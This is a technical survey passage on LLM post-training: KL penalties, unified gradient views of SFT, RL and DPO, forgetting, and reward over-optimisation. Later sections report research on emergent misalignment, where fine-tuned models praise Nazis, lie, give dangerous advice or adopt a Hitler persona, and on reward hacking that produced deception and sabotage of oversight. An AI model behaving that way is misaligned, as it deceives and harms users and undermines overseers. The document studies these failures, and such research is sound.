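With a weak penalty, the swapped version gives the worst response about five million times as often as intended. If A were a harmful answer, a developer who relied on the posterior formula would badly underestimate the risk. The Bayesian reading also fails because λ depends on the rewards and reference probabilities of all the responses, so the "evidence" for one response would change whenever another response's reward did.

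Tang and Munos trained policies on problems with 100 possible actions and measured their distance from π_opt. The correct gradient brought the policy closer, but left a gap that depended on the number of samples per update. Differentiating k1 or k3 brought it no closer. With k3, the policy instead approached the optimum of the swapped objective, as the theory predicts.

For language models, the size of the effect depends on how far training moves the policy. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on maths problems, the correct gradient and the k3 version gave similar rewards at the same KL divergence, because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. When the same model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, it started far from its target. The correct gradient then steadily reduced the KL divergence, while the k3 version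 made little progress.

Another complication in text generation is that programs often compute a separate penalty for each token and ignore how that token affects later penalties. Tang and Munos found that a gradient for the whole sequence reduced the divergence faster than this method did.

### Putting the penalty in the reward

PPO programs for RLHF usually subtract the penalty from the reward and don't differentiate it. With k1, this gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared both placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems:

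| Estimate | Placement | Correct average gradient? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | No | Stable |

Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and noise caused the collapse with k3 in the reward. For whole responses, the algebra gives a more specific reason. The average update then maximises

expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

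The last term *rewards* the policy for making the reference policy's responses unlikely. It grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving any one of those responses approaches zero, so the objective has no maximum.

Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward gave better models. With β = 0.05, Qwen's relative accuracy gains over k3 in the loss averaged 6% on maths tests and 19% on university science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should use unbiased gradients by default.

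That is sensible advice, but the same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong. In the table of optima at β = 0.1, the swapped penalty holds the policy much closer to the reference. Shah and colleagues also found that lower β gave better scores with either method, so part of the advantage may come from a weaker effective penalty. Comparing the models at equal KL divergence would help separate the two effects.

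Even k1 in the reward is no longer guaranteed to give the gradient of J when an older version of the model generated the samples, as often happens in large training runs. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reweight such samples to recover the intended gradient. The exact weights for whole responses can vary so much that Shah and colleagues consider them impractical for long texts. In their runs with old samples, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable where it failed without a penalty, although neither gave the gradient of J.

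## Does a shared gradient formula make methods equivalent?

A program that differentiates the wrong KL estimate still produces an update of the same general form as a correct program. Both compute a weighted sum,

Σ w(y) ∇log π(y),

over some set of responses y. A positive weight w(y) pushes a response's probability up, and a negative weight pushes it down. Since 2025, several papers have used this formula or a close relative to argue that the main alignment methods are versions of a single method.

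### Four methods in one template

REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, often eight, and scores each response against its group. The template covers both, along with SFT and DPO:

| Method | Source of the responses | Weight | Can the weight be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed examples | 1 | No |
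| REINFORCE | The current policy | Reward, often minus a baseline | Yes, if the reward is below the baseline |
| GRPO | A group from the current or a recent policy | (Reward − group mean) / group standard deviation | Yes, for below-average responses |
| DPO | Fixed pairs | ±β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) | Yes, for the rejected response |

Suppose a GRPO group consists of A, B, B and C from the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so A gets a weight of −1.41, each B gets 0 and C gets +1.41. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing about that prompt from the rewards. Full GRPO also has a KL penalty, corrects for samples that come from a slightly older version of the model, and uses clipping to switch off updates that would move a probability too far.

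### Why almost every method fits

Any loss that depends on the model only through the log-probabilities of some responses fits this template. By the chain rule, each weight is the derivative of the loss with respect to one log-probability.

In the three-response example, the template can describe any update to the policy. Adding the same number to every score has no effect on the policy, so we only need to consider changes to the three scores that sum to zero. If we use those changes as the weights, the template gives exactly that update. It can therefore describe training that makes either the best or the worst response more likely.

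So if two methods fit the template, we can conclude only that both train on log-probabilities. What the model learns depends on the weights and on where the responses come from.

### Formulas with a free function

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* claims that DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO are special cases of one objective. It calls this objective ΨPO, but its definition differs from the one described earlier. In the survey, ΨPO is the average of Ψ(z), where z is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's.

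Its theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, which stops updating on a pair once the gap reaches 1. The other methods appear in a table without a proof and don't fit the definition. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. SimPO has no reference policy and divides log-probabilities by response length. ORPO adds an SFT term, and GRPO uses rewards for fresh samples.

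Even the methods that fit can have different optima, as DPO and IPO do. The definition requires only that Ψ be convex, which allows Ψ(z) = z. Minimising that would train a model to prefer the rejected responses.

Some families of losses offer a stronger guarantee than a shared gradient formula. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* presents a family that includes DPO, and every loss in it has the same optimal policy.

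A third unification treats alignment as measurement. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, argue that RLHF and its variants estimate a divergence between a distribution of preferred or safe responses and one of rejected or harmful responses. Many divergences equal the highest possible value of

average of T(y) over preferred responses − average of f*(T(y)) over rejected responses,

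where T can be almost any function and f* depends on the divergence. If we calculate T from a policy's implicit reward, we can train the policy to maximise this expression. Haldar and colleagues match KTO with the total variation distance and BCO, which trains the policy as a classifier of good and bad responses, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. DPO gets a divergence of its own.

The loss matches the divergence only at the optimum. The divergence is also fixed by the dataset before training starts, so we can't directly infer what a method's policy will do from which divergence it estimates. To work that out, we need the function T that achieves the maximum.

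A follow-up by Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), *f-GRPO and Beyond*, gives a formula for the resulting policies. Its proof has a gap, because it lets the implicit reward take any values, whereas a policy's probabilities have to sum to 1. An adjustable constant for each prompt would fix this. With that constant, unlimited comparisons of all three pairs and β = 1, the formula gives these optima in the three-response example:

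| Divergence or method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | 0.257 | 0.315 | 0.428 |
| DPO, for comparison | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Jensen–Shannon, KL or reverse KL | 0.096 | 0.240 | 0.664 |
| Pearson χ² | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 |

The same framework can thus produce a policy that gives the best response 43% of the time or one that almost always gives it.

Experiments show large differences even where the formula predicts none. The follow-up trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to refuse harmful requests and tested it on SALAD, a safety benchmark. Attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time after training with the Jensen–Shannon loss, 56.5% with the KL loss and 8.8% with the reverse KL loss. One likely reason is that refusals and compliant answers hardly overlap. The ideal implicit rewards are then infinite, and the result depends on how far training with each loss moves the implicit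 rewards towards those values.

The same methods also fit other frameworks. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* interprets both RLHF and DPO as maximising mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

### Adding SFT to reinforcement learning

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the gradients of SFT, REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and several hybrids as a product of four parts:

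mask × (1/denominator) × advantage × ∇π(y).

The mask is 0 or 1 and implements clipping. The advantage is the score the method gives a response. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), this is the template with weight mask × advantage × π(y)/denominator.

SFT uses the current policy as the denominator, so its weight is 1. GRPO uses the policy that generated the samples. Some methods that train on other models' solutions set the denominator to 1 because the probabilities under which those solutions were generated are unknown. Their weights are then proportional to π(y), as in dynamic fine-tuning. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that this adds considerable bias.

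They derive the formula from what they call a common objective,

expected reward − μ KL(π_demo ‖ π),

where π_demo is the distribution of the demonstrations. Its gradient is the policy gradient plus μ times the SFT gradient. They conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning optimise a single objective and can be combined without intrinsic conflict.

The algebra is correct, but we could combine any two objectives by adding them. Suppose the demonstrations in our example contain A, B and C in the reference proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. SFT alone would reproduce those proportions, and reinforcement learning alone would always answer C. With μ = 1, the common objective is the one with the swapped KL penalty from the previous section, and its optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566. The gradients of the two terms cancel there, so training stops. The two terms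 share an optimum only in special cases, such as when every demonstration earns the maximum reward.

The framework did lead to a useful hybrid method, hybrid post-training (HPT). For each problem, the model makes eight attempts. If enough of them succeed, HPT applies reinforcement learning, and otherwise it applies SFT to a worked solution. For Qwen models, one success is enough. This makes sense because GRPO's weights are all zero when every attempt fails. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.7% after HPT, compared with 44.5% after SFT, 43.1% after GRPO and 46.5% after SFT followed by GRPO. These results support the switching rule, but neither the rule nor its threshold follows from the common objective.

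Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) extend the framework to DPO in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*. They consider a version that, like SPIN, pairs each demonstration with a rejected sample from the model. The DPO gradient then splits into weighted SFT on the demonstration and REINFORCE with a negative reward on the sample.

This split is exact at each step if the samples come from the current policy. It doesn't apply to standard DPO, whose rejected responses come from a fixed dataset. Unlike a typical reward, the "reward" here depends on the demonstration and changes as the policy does. If this reward were the same for every sample, the REINFORCE half would average to zero, as in linear SPIN, and only SFT would remain.

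Yan and colleagues used the split to combine DPO on a few demonstrations with GRPO on many other problems. The sizes of the two gradients were hard to balance because DPO works with whole responses and GRPO clips individual tokens, so they replaced the REINFORCE half of DPO with GRPO using negative weights. The resulting method is no longer equivalent to DPO. They report that, with just 128 randomly chosen demonstrations, it matched other hybrids that had the full dataset.

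### Turning GRPO into SFT

Two sections ago, we showed that when rewards are 0 or 1, the policy gradient for a prompt is exactly the success rate times the SFT gradient on the model's own successes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive a similar formula from GRPO in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, but only after removing several terms.

They remove the KL penalty because a program can check correctness and length, which leaves no unreliable reward model to guard against. They remove the division by the standard deviation because it gives too much weight to groups whose rewards barely differ. Then they stop subtracting the group mean, which turns the update into REINFORCE. Finally, they set the reward to 1 for correct responses within a length limit and 0 for all others. The remaining update is SFT on the model's own short, correct solutions.

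We can see how much each removal matters by applying them in turn to the three-response example with β = 1. For the first row, Haldar and colleagues prove in the *f-GRPO* paper that each full round of GRPO, without clipping and with very large groups, leads to the policy proportional to π_ref × exp(standardised reward/β). Repeating this until the policy stops changing gives:

| Update | A | B | C |
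|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.056 | 0.194 | 0.750 |
| No division by the standard deviation | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Also no KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Also no subtraction of the mean | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two removals change the optimum. At GRPO's final policy the standard deviation of the reward is 0.57, so dividing by it has the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 0.57. Removing the mean only rescales the expected gradient, by a factor of 8/7 for groups of eight. The equivalence in *GRPO is equivalent to SFT* therefore holds for a simplified GRPO with a different optimum from the original.

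The simplified method cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. But in two further experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that the method is sensitive to details that the shared formula does not specify.

One concerns the weights. GRPO, as they write it, divides each response's gradient by the response's length. When they kept this division, response length and accuracy both fell to almost zero after about 250 steps. Dividing instead by the length of the longest response in the batch made training stable.

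The algebra suggests that removing the group mean from GRPO is harmless only if the program also stops dividing by each response's own length. Without the mean, dividing by length gives exactly the policy gradient for a reward of 1/length per correct response. A model that always solves a problem in 1,000 tokens would then get an average reward of 0.001, while one that guesses in 10 tokens and is right 5% of the time would get 0.005. Subtracting the mean helps prevent training from favoring the short guesses, because short wrong answers get large negative weights.

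The other experiment compared training on fresh samples with generating a large batch, training on all of it and repeating this seven times. Both versions used the same loss and filter. With fresh samples, a 7-billion-parameter model quickly learned to give shorter answers without losing accuracy. With the older samples, its answers became only slightly shorter and its accuracy fell substantially.

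### Is SFT missing a weight?

Comparing formulas can also suggest improvements to SFT. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, begin with the policy gradient for 0/1 rewards and subtract the success rate p as a baseline:

p × (1 − p) × [average of ∇log π(y) over correct responses − average of ∇log π(y) over incorrect responses].

The factor p is the chance that the model finds a correct response, and 1 − p is the weight that response then gets. SFT supplies a correct response every time, so the derivation replaces the factor p with 1, drops the incorrect responses and uses the demonstration in place of the model's own successes. The result is the SFT gradient multiplied by 1 − p. On this view, ordinary SFT lacks a weight that would make it concentrate on problems the model can't yet solve.

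Wen and colleagues state that this substitution is not an algebraic identity. Its result depends on whether the policy gradient is written with the baseline. Without the baseline, the gradient is p times the average over correct responses, and replacing p with 1 gives ordinary SFT. Since the baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient, the derivation doesn't establish which weight is right.

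The extra weight may still be a good idea. Their method estimates p from two attempts per problem. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 57.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training with this method, compared with 56.4% before training, 52.2% after ordinary SFT and 59.4% after GRPO. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 24.2% with either this method or SFT, and 36.2% with GRPO. The method did better than random weights in their tests, so smaller updates alone probably don't explain the gains.

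## Do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave a model with the same behaviour?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning can share a gradient formula. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write even the gradient of ordinary SFT as a policy gradient with a proxy reward. But ordinary SFT trains a model on responses that people or other models wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own responses. Most comparisons of the two methods therefore change the training text as well as the loss, and either could cause a difference between the trained models.

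### Reweighting the model's own responses

Suppose that B and C in the three-response example are both correct and A is wrong. The model starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Several kinds of training make it correct all or nearly all of the time:

| Training | A | B | C | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct responses | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
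| Policy gradient, stopped at a 99% success rate | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| SFT on a teacher that always answers C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |

The first method removes A and rescales the rest, so B stays one and a half times as common as C. The third also removes B, a correct response. The task didn't require that change, which came entirely from the teacher's examples.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, among all policies that always succeed, the one in the first row (the starting policy restricted to its correct responses) has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. They argue that reinforcement learning tends towards this policy even without a KL penalty, because each update only reweights responses the model already gives.

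According to their theorem, policy gradient methods converge to the closest solution, but the proof assumes that each round of training fits the reweighted distribution almost exactly. That assumption holds for reward-weighted regression but not for ordinary policy gradient methods. In the second row, where the model has one adjustable score per response, B's score rises faster than C's because the model samples B more often. The closest policy with a 99% success rate has a divergence of 0.64 from the starting model, so the policy gradient moves the model further than necessary, though the result is still much closer to the starting model than the copy of the teacher is.

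### Forgetting old skills

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this matters for skills that the new task doesn't involve. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, then measured its scores on unrelated benchmarks. They did dozens of training runs with different settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at the same level of new-task performance. Reinforcement learning barely changed the scores on the unrelated benchmarks, while SFT lowered them substantially, most of all after training on maths.

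This comparison matched the prompts but not the responses. The SFT solutions came from DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for science, both much larger models. A further experiment on the science questions separated two possible causes, the source of the responses and the use of incorrect responses as negative examples:

| Method | Who wrote the responses? | Negative examples? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
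| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Little |
| REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards | The model itself | No | Little |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Much |
| SFT | Other models | No | Much |

The second method, SFT on successful responses freshly sampled from the model itself, behaved like GRPO and unlike SFT on GPT-4o's answers. The source of the responses therefore seems to matter more than whether the method is called SFT or reinforcement learning, or whether it uses negative examples.

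Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues tested as predictors of forgetting, the best was KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured on the new task. In a toy problem, a small network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one in an image. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying clothes, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

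Two more experiments kept the SFT loss and changed only its targets. In the toy problem, SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When SFT used data from a model trained by reinforcement learning, it reached the same balance of learning and forgetting as that model. SFT can therefore preserve old skills if its examples are close enough to what the model already does.

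Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that seems to conflict with this account. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. The final model forgot less than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. It also retained 72.5% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 59.0% after SFT.

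However, they measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule concerns divergence on the new one. The reinforcement learning run also started from the SFT model, so the two methods differed in starting point and amount of training. The result is a reason to doubt that output divergence alone explains forgetting, but it doesn't refute the rule.

The theoretical paper *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a model that mixes one old behaviour with one new one. Supervised fine-tuning reproduces the frequencies in its data, so its optimum includes the old behaviour only if some of the examples do. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty preserves the old behaviour, but its target already includes that behaviour. This explains why a KL penalty or some old data helps prevent forgetting, but it can't explain Shenfeld and colleagues'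 experiments, which used neither.

### Does SFT only memorise?

Besides forgetting old skills, a model can fail to apply a new one when the task changes slightly. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule.

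Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same amount of computation. These are the scores under the new rules, in per cent:

| Task | Start | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

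Supervised fine-tuning nearly eliminated the model's ability to follow the new navigation rule, while reinforcement learning improved it. But the training data differed in more than who wrote the answers, because during reinforcement learning the model could revise its answer several times after feedback from a checker. In a separate test on the text card game, ten rounds of checking improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for one round.

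*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the collapse and traced much of it to the prompts. It used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles. It solved none when the prompt renamed the commands, but it was still writing the old ones, and it solved 93% when the program accepted them. The model had learned the puzzle but ignored the instructions, which had never varied in training.

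Lin and colleagues then gave the commands random names in each training example and stated those names in the prompt. With the same SFT loss, the success rate on new names rose from 0 to between 84% and 92%. Their reinforcement learning model, which first went through a short SFT stage, scored between 55% and 76%.

Varied prompts helped less in the card game. Success rose from about 24% to 70% when the face cards were worth 5 or 7, but stayed below 10% when they were worth more than 10. Adding worked solutions to the training data raised success with the higher-value cards to about 90%. These solutions came from a model that Lin and colleagues had trained on the game with reinforcement learning. SFT could transfer what that model had learned, but the experiment doesn't show that SFT would have done as well without reinforcement learning.

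Another possible confounder is the amount of data. In the usual comparison, SFT trains on one correct solution per problem, whereas reinforcement learning might generate eight attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one solution per problem scored lower on them, though it did about as well as reinforcement learning on maths.

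The gap shrank as Hou and colleagues matched more of the data. With about 39,000 correct solutions, the number that reinforcement learning had produced, SFT came close to the reinforcement learning model. When they added about 98,000 incorrect solutions to match the total number of attempts, SFT did as well as the reinforcement learning model or better. They suggest that wrong solutions can still contain useful steps. They also found that larger datasets covered more of the rare solution methods, which helped on other tasks.

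The best SFT model did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its training examples came from the model trained with reinforcement learning. The other 10% came from Qwen3-14B, a larger model. As in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, SFT matched reinforcement learning by training on outputs from a model that reinforcement learning had already trained.

Some of the measured gap may also come from answer format. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, the untrained model scored 9.2%, and SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions lowered this to 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model probably gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.7%, but we can't tell how much of that gain came from better reasoning.

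The effect of SFT also depends on the teacher. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, which even beat the reinforcement learning models on a set of difficult science questions. The paper attributes the difference to how well the teacher's solutions suited each student.

The original observation still holds, since SFT on a narrow dataset of answers from another source often generalises badly. But these replies undermine the explanation that the SFT loss itself causes memorisation, because the same loss gives good results with different data.

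### Emergent misalignment after SFT and reinforcement learning

For safety, the most worrying kind of generalisation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example from 2025, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

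*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports emergent misalignment after both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. The OpenAI researchers used SFT to train GPT-4o on incorrect answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Both models gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. Reinforcement learning can therefore cause emergent misalignment using only scores for the model's own answers, without examples of bad answers from another source.

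Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on versions of the models without earlier safety training. These versions became about as misaligned as the safety-trained ones under SFT, but substantially more misaligned under reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when the model generates its own training data. This fits the idea of reweighting, because if a model rarely gives malicious answers, there are few to reinforce.

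But each method was applied to a different model, so this was not a controlled comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning. Evidence also suggests that SFT draws on something already present in the model. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they interpret as a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. After reinforcement learning, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

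Developers are unlikely to reward bad advice deliberately, but they may accidentally reward cheating. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment in a production reinforcement learning setting. After later training on human feedback, that model was misaligned only in some contexts.

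In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of whether a model's own samples protect it. They misaligned one copy of a model and used it to teach another copy on harmless prompts. In SFT, the student trained on the teacher's responses. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the responses and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for those tokens.

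Misalignment passed to the student in both cases, and more strongly under on-policy distillation. This is consistent with *RL's Razor* because the training targets differ. When a task has many correct solutions, a model can learn one close to its starting point. On-policy distillation rewards the student for matching one distribution, the teacher's, so the student moves towards the misaligned teacher even though it trains on its own samples.

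The length of training also affects a model's behaviour, even when the method and dataset stay the same. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early removed it while retaining 93% of task performance on average. The result of comparing SFT with reinforcement learning could therefore depend on when each run stopped.

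### Changing only the prompt

Inoculation prompting is a cleaner test of framing's effect because it doesn't change the SFT loss or the target responses. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained models on prompts with an added instruction that requested the unwanted behaviour, then tested them without that instruction. In one experiment, every training response was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

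They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. Misalignment on unrelated questions fell sharply for all three. The model still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and showed it when the instruction was absent.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad responses less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The SFT gradient supports this. If a model has one adjustable score per response, a training step on response y raises that response's score in proportion to 1 − π(y|x). Suppose the model gives a malicious response 1% of the time normally and 90% of the time when the prompt requests it. Adding the request then reduces this factor from 0.99 to 0.10. The smaller update also applies to a prompt that ordinary users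 won't write.

Control experiments favour this explanation. A similar instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code gave no protection, and neither did a meaningless string. A paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly an instruction brings out a trait before training, the better it tends to prevent the model from learning that trait. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, which the model can learn to associate with the bad behaviour.

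Framing can therefore change what a model learns, but only if it is in the training data. If a developer wrote in a paper that the insecure code was for teaching security but left the prompts unchanged, every training update would be the same. When the original study of emergent misalignment changed the prompts so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class, training on the same code no longer caused misalignment on standard questions.

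Dubiński and colleagues found that the protection was incomplete. When they worded the test questions like those classroom requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Inoculated models had a similar weakness. In one experiment, after training, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in a particular format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated these answers in most runs. But including that instruction in the test brought the rate close to 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona.

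They also tested whether the source of the responses matters when the prompts, the loss and the inoculation instruction stay the same. They trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by Qwen3-32B. When the test repeated the training instruction, the model trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the model trained on Qwen's. Only the model trained on Qwen's answers also misbehaved under harmless instructions with similar wording. In a repeat with other models, training on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so the benefit isn't reliable.

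An inoculation prompt reframes fixed responses in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it also changes which responses the model samples. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning in this way began exploring risky advice earlier. The prompt can therefore supply more bad behaviour to reinforce while making that behaviour less surprising. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites evidence that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has nevertheless used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

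## Which safety claims survive an equivalence?

An inoculation prompt changes a model because it is in the training data, but a developer's reasons for choosing a method usually are not in the data. This is the basis of a general argument against calling a method safe because of the reasoning behind it.

### The argument and its two premises

A training method takes a starting model, a dataset, some settings and a series of random draws, and returns a trained model. Suppose that

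1. a safety property depends only on the trained model, and
2. two methods return the same trained model.

When two alignment methods are mathematically equivalent, either both of the models they produce have a given safety property or neither does. Swapping the methods' rationales would not change either model, so neither model is safe because of its rationale.

The logic is trivial, so any dispute has to be about the premises. The first premise holds for claims about how often a model helps with a crime or whether it has a hidden goal. It fails for claims about harm done during training, because an agent that learns by trial and error on the live internet could damage a website before training ends, even if the finished model is identical to one trained offline. It also fails for claims about what the developers know, because two teams could have identical models when only one has the records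 to predict how its model will fail.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the strength of the equivalence:

| Relation between the methods | What the trained models must share | Safety claims that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same updates, from the same start, on the same data and random draws | Everything | Every claim about the model, even on unfamiliar prompts |
| Same expected gradient | The average first step | Claims about what training reinforces on average from given weights |
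| Same loss after a change of variables | The best-fitting solutions for any dataset | Claims about those solutions, including flaws due to poor data |
| Same optimum | Output frequencies after perfect training | Claims about the optimum only |
| Same gradient formula with different weights | Nothing | None |

DPO and RLHF as a whole are equivalent only in their optimum. At that optimum, both methods would give the worst response 18% of the time in the three-response example, so an objection to that rate applies to both. But a claim about the model's goals doesn't transfer from one method to the other, which is why the Bayesian result couldn't settle the conditioning hypothesis.

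The argument also implies that anyone who says one method is safer than another should be able to say whether the trained models differ somewhere or the added safety comes from something outside the models.

### "No reward model, so no reward hacking"

DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still open to reward hacking, which is a mismatch between the reward and what people want. DPO's implicit reward can have that mismatch too. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) contrasts explicit reward models, which become unreliable on unfamiliar responses, with DPO's implicit reward, which "remains inherently aligned with the policy throughout optimization". That alignment holds by definition, since we calculate the implicit reward from the policy, so it doesn't show that the reward matches what people want.

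The usual symptom is over-optimisation, in which further training raises the measured reward while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for explicit reward models. They let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of people, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised policies against the second one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

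gain = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks and then declines. According to the formula, all of it has gone by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern without a reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF with seven values of β each. GPT-4 judged the results on 256 posts. With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty usually peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no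 decline with IPO.

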